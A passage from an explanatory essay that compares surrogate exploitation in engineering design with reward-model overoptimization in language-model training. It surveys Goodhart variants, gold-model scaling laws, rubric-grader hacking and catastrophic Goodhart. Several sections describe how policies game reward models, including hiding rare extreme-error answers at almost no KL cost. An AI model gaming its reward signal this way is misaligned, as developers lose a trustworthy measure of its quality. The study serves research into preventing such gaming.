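
The weights made a large difference, but the test favoured the method. Choi wrote the surrogate and its uncertainty as formulas, and the uncertainty rises in the region where the surrogate overestimates most. The calculation also used the true value of $T$. When Choi estimated $T$ from validation data, the estimate was too low and most of the bounds became useless. Even with the true $T$, the method certified only 0.3% of the candidates at a 95% level.

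The theoretical guarantee holds only with the exact weights, so it doesn't strictly cover the practical method, which estimates them. It also requires known designs wherever the optimizer may propose candidates, and Choi does not say where the known designs in the test lay. The formula for $q(x)$ is exact only for an optimizer that samples designs at random with the probabilities it gives, which gradient ascent does not do.

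The guarantee is also for one random candidate from the optimizer. Choi points out that it doesn't cover the set of accepted candidates. An engineer who builds the design with the highest lower bound has made a further selection, so that design is not a random candidate either. Ma and Zhao measured the effect of selection on simpler, unweighted bounds, using 120 known candidates and an allowed failure rate of 20%. The bounds failed 12% to 23% of the time on random candidates and up to 99% of the time on the best-predicted of 100 candidates, depending on the surrogate. The floor from an audit of 120 selected designs failed at most 15% of the time. Ma and Zhao did not test weighted bounds, which might do better because they give more weight to errors at high predictions.

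## Comparison with Goodhart's law and overoptimized reward models

Goodhart's law describes how measures of all kinds fail once people optimize them. Developers of language models call this failure overoptimization or reward hacking. Kim and colleagues treat reward hacking and surrogate exploitation as one problem, and suggest applying offline optimization methods to language models. Much of the mathematics is the same, but engineers can usually measure how good a design really is, while developers often have no comparable way to measure the quality of an answer.

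### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can separate it from the goal:

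- **Regressional:** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** Selection reaches unusual cases, where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** The person using the proxy intervenes in the system and changes the relationship.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with different goals exploits the proxy.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule corrects it. Smith and Winkler make this correction by shrinking the estimates.

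The extremal variant covers searches that leave the region of the training data, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In the first, the model is too simple or has too little data, and its error is small only in the observed region. The earlier surrogate with an error of $0.1x^3$ is an example. In the second, the system itself behaves differently outside that region, as when the flow separates from a wing but every training example had attached flow.

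Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as keeping every case whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. Such a search would pass over a tiny ripple in the middle of the data, but gradient ascent can stop there. Neither variant describes this failure, so the taxonomy misses the spurious local optima that come from errors in slope.

### Whether the other two variants apply to an optimizer

Manheim and Garrabrant give a design problem as one example of the causal variant. An engineer uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but the windmills slow the wind and invalidate the model. The remedy is to model the wind with the windmills in place.

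Most shape optimization has no such effect, because the surrogate's input describes the whole shape, and the drag of that shape doesn't depend on why anyone chose it. A surrogate may still learn a misleading correlation. If the longer cars in its data also have smoother rears, it may predict that lengthening any car reduces drag. This resembles a causal mistake, but it belongs to the extremal variant because the error occurs at a combination of features missing from the data.

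The causal variant of Goodhart's law applies when the input omits an important variable. Suppose the technicians who fired a ceramic at higher temperatures also used purer powder, and the dataset records only the temperature. The surrogate will predict stronger ceramics at high temperatures, even for a factory that uses ordinary powder. Held-out data from the same technicians won't reveal the mistake.

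The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires an agent with its own goals, which a design optimizer lacks. Even in an attack on an image classifier, the goal belongs to the person running the attack. People around an optimizer can have such goals, however. If a manufacturer pays a supplier more for lower predicted drag, the supplier profits from any shape whose drag the surrogate underestimates. Adding a check may not stop the supplier, who can learn about it and work around it, but an optimizer can exploit a check only if someone includes it in the search.

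### The gold-model experiment

A learned reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives higher scores to the ones they prefer. Developers use its scores to steer a language model, called the policy, towards better answers.

Measuring overoptimization directly would take very many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy for the proxy's score and tracked the policy's gold score.

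They used best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, much as a designer might screen $n$ random wing designs. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far optimization has moved the policy $\pi$ from the initial policy $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and took its square root as the distance:

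$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Drawing 1,000 answers gives a distance of 2.4, and drawing 60,000 gives only 3.2.

As optimization continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. With the initial policy's reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

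$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ peak is at a distance of 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

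Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute part of the shortfall in gold reward to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. For normal errors, they derive the same formula as Smith and Winkler's shrinkage, which implies that the gold reward should keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. The regressional variant therefore can't explain why the gold reward fell. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, which they link to $\beta$, a coefficient in their fitted curves for gold reward.

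Larger proxies reached higher gold rewards. With reinforcement learning, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using four times as much data brought a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same data brought none.

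In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance from the initial policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. KL distances also aren't comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves much farther from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ does for the same gain.

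### What later work has confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preferences and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits their results.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found overoptimization when a language model grades answers against a written list of criteria. They trained policies with a weak grader and a strong one, and compared the grades with those of three leading models. Among the medical criteria that the weak grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical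 benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weak grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other policy's score was still improving when training ended.

True quality does not always fall as a proxy is optimized further. A constant error, for example, is as harmless in a reward model as in a surrogate (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) lists four possible patterns for true quality: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise.

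Their theorem states that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this claim is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.20 for one answer, 0.016 for the best-scoring of 10, 0.25 for the best of 700 and almost zero for the best of 10,000, so the curve turns more than once. For best-of-$n$, the conclusion holds if the average true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a fall in true reward doesn't prove that the search has passed its best point.

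Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the harm. If a proxy reverses the order of the best fifth of answers, strong optimization converges on an answer at the 80th percentile of true quality, while reversing the order of the worst fifth does little harm. When they refined their grading criteria by comparing several excellent answers, overoptimization began later in training but still occurred.

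Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had lacked. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given response suits the current prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

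$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because the data cover a limited number of responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about $2pM$ random draws, and the best draw's lead over the average grows at the same slow rate as the optimizer's curse.

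They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the peak gold reward grew as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. Plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. The theory limits how much the gold reward can rise but doesn't explain why it later falls, because it defines the proxy as the average true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward.

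### Why the tail of the error distribution matters

Developers commonly penalize KL divergence to keep a policy close to where its reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when this works. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of larger values falls at least exponentially, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential, which leaves extreme values comparatively common.

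With heavy tails, a policy can obtain an enormous proxy reward at almost no KL cost. It gives ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very occasionally, one with an extreme error. Suppose the policy makes errors above $t$ occur with probability $10/t$, which raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The divergence depends on how rare such errors were to begin with:

| Threshold $t$ | Answers with extreme errors | KL if the original probability was $t^{-3}$ | KL if it was $e^{-t}$ |
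|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty for exploiting them shrinks towards zero as the errors become more extreme. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before optimization. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

The penalty preserves true gains when the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises the expected true reward without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail determines whether optimizing too far is useless or harmful.

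Even light-tailed errors can mislead optimization if they are not independent of the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers whose true reward is more than 1 away from the average, but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Almost every extremely high proxy score then belongs to an answer whose true reward is at most 1 above average.

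Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13. So heavy tails probably don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error in that case depends on the true reward, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's models had heavier tails.

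*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which limits the weight a policy can give to extreme scores. This keeps the proxy reward bounded for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

### Whether these assumptions hold in design

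Some design methods optimize the same trade-off. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $r$ is the proxy reward. Replacing $\pi_0$ with a generative model of realistic shapes and $r$ with negative predicted cost gives the distribution that Vlastelica and colleagues used to design tools for guiding water.

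The catastrophic policy has no direct counterpart in wing design, because a designer who builds one wing can't hide an extreme error among thousands of ordinary wings. A second result of Kwa and colleagues does have a counterpart, because it concerns keeping only the candidates whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually leaves candidates that are no better, on average, than a random one. If the errors are light-tailed and meet a slightly stricter condition, the average true value of the remaining candidates keeps rising. The earlier calculation for wings assumed normal errors, which meet this condition, so a wider search kept finding truly better wings.

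The engineer's choices partly determine how heavy the tail is. If the candidate shapes follow a normal distribution, a network of piecewise linear units has light-tailed predictions, because they grow at most in proportion to the distance from the data, while a cubic polynomial can have heavy-tailed ones. A ratio can also have a heavy tail. If an engineer divides lift by a predicted drag with a normal error, the result has a power-law tail, because the predicted drag is occasionally just above zero. A lower limit on drag, such as the theoretical induced drag, removes that tail. Limits on the design variables also bound a smooth surrogate's error, but the bounded error can still be much larger than any real improvement.

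The assumption of an unlimited true reward fails in design, since no wing has negative drag. Independence usually fails too, because surrogates are least accurate on unusual shapes. The 100 unusual wings in the earlier example had normal errors but still misled the search, as the ordinary answers do in Kwa and colleagues' example. The favourable theorem therefore gives an engineer little assurance, and the unfavourable one is more useful as a warning about objectives that can produce extreme predictions.

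### Comparing the two problems premise by premise

| Premise | Design | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the proxy | Simulations or tests | People's choices between answers |
| Search | Gradient-based or evolutionary | Best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning |
| What the search returns | Usually one design | A policy that answers many prompts |
| Protection from errors | Pessimistic training, uncertainty and distance penalties | Ensembles, pessimism, KL penalties |
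| Final evaluator | Solver or physical test | Human judgment, or another model |

Standard reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's scores, whereas a gradient-based design search also uses the surrogate's slopes, a difference not shown in the first two rows. Narrow ripples that trap such a search are therefore mainly a problem for design optimization.

The remedies for the two problems overlap closely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models, averaging their weights, and separating out the part of the score that reflects only an answer's length. Allen and colleagues used ensembles for their airfoils. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) penalizes answers that are unlikely under the initial policy, so that drawing more answers no longer makes the result worse. Pessimistic surrogates serve the same purpose in offline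 design.

Checking is more effective when the search returns a single design than when it returns a policy. An engineer can simulate the one wing that will be built. A policy produces new answers after training, so its developers can check only a sample, and a good average can conceal rare but serious failures. Best-of-$n$ lies in between because it returns one answer per prompt, which someone could check before using it.

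The most important difference is in the evaluator, because an engineer who distrusts a simulator can build a prototype and measure it. Gao and colleagues note that their gold model captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, and leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want. Mahmoud and colleagues show how large that second gap can be. Even after training with the strong grader, the model gave answers that were more complete but less accurate and less concise than the original's. Judges who used the written criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original, and no measurement settles which group was right.

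This difference has exceptions on both sides. A program can often check an answer in mathematics or coding, which makes those tasks more like engineering. And the results of a physical experiment can be misinterpreted. Ma and Zhao describe an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds after an AI model had ranked candidate crystals. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

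### Lessons that transfer

Designers can routinely plot true performance against the strength of the search. Gao and colleagues found the peak only because they evaluated policies at many distances from the initial policy. An engineer who can run a dozen simulations could run them on designs from different stages of one search, instead of running them all on the final candidates. Khalaf and colleagues similarly choose $n$ using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. Both approaches require some true evaluations.

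Zhang and colleagues' result supports collecting more data near the best designs, since errors there do the most harm. The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rule applies less well to engineering design because it assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. Neighbouring wings have similar drag, and a surrogate can use this to find a good wing that nobody has simulated, so engineers can't use the rule to decide how far to search.

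Language model developers could in turn adopt selection-aware audits, in which people judge the answers that the reward model ranks highest instead of random pairs. Ma and Zhao also prove that if every conclusion is based on true evaluations, errors in the proxy can waste evaluations but can't invalidate the conclusions. For language models, this supports keeping the judges who decide when to stop training separate from the reward model, although the guarantee depends on how reliable those judges are.

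Trust-region methods suggest checking the actual gain against the predicted one before each further round of optimization. Gao and colleagues estimate what regular retraining could add. If developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the fitted curve predicts an extra gold reward of

$$\beta d\ln k.$$

With four stages this is about $1.4\,\beta d$. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages and that each stage is long enough for the curve to hold. Retraining leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged, so developers would still have to correct for the optimizer's curse after every stage, as an engineer does when choosing the best of several noisy simulations.
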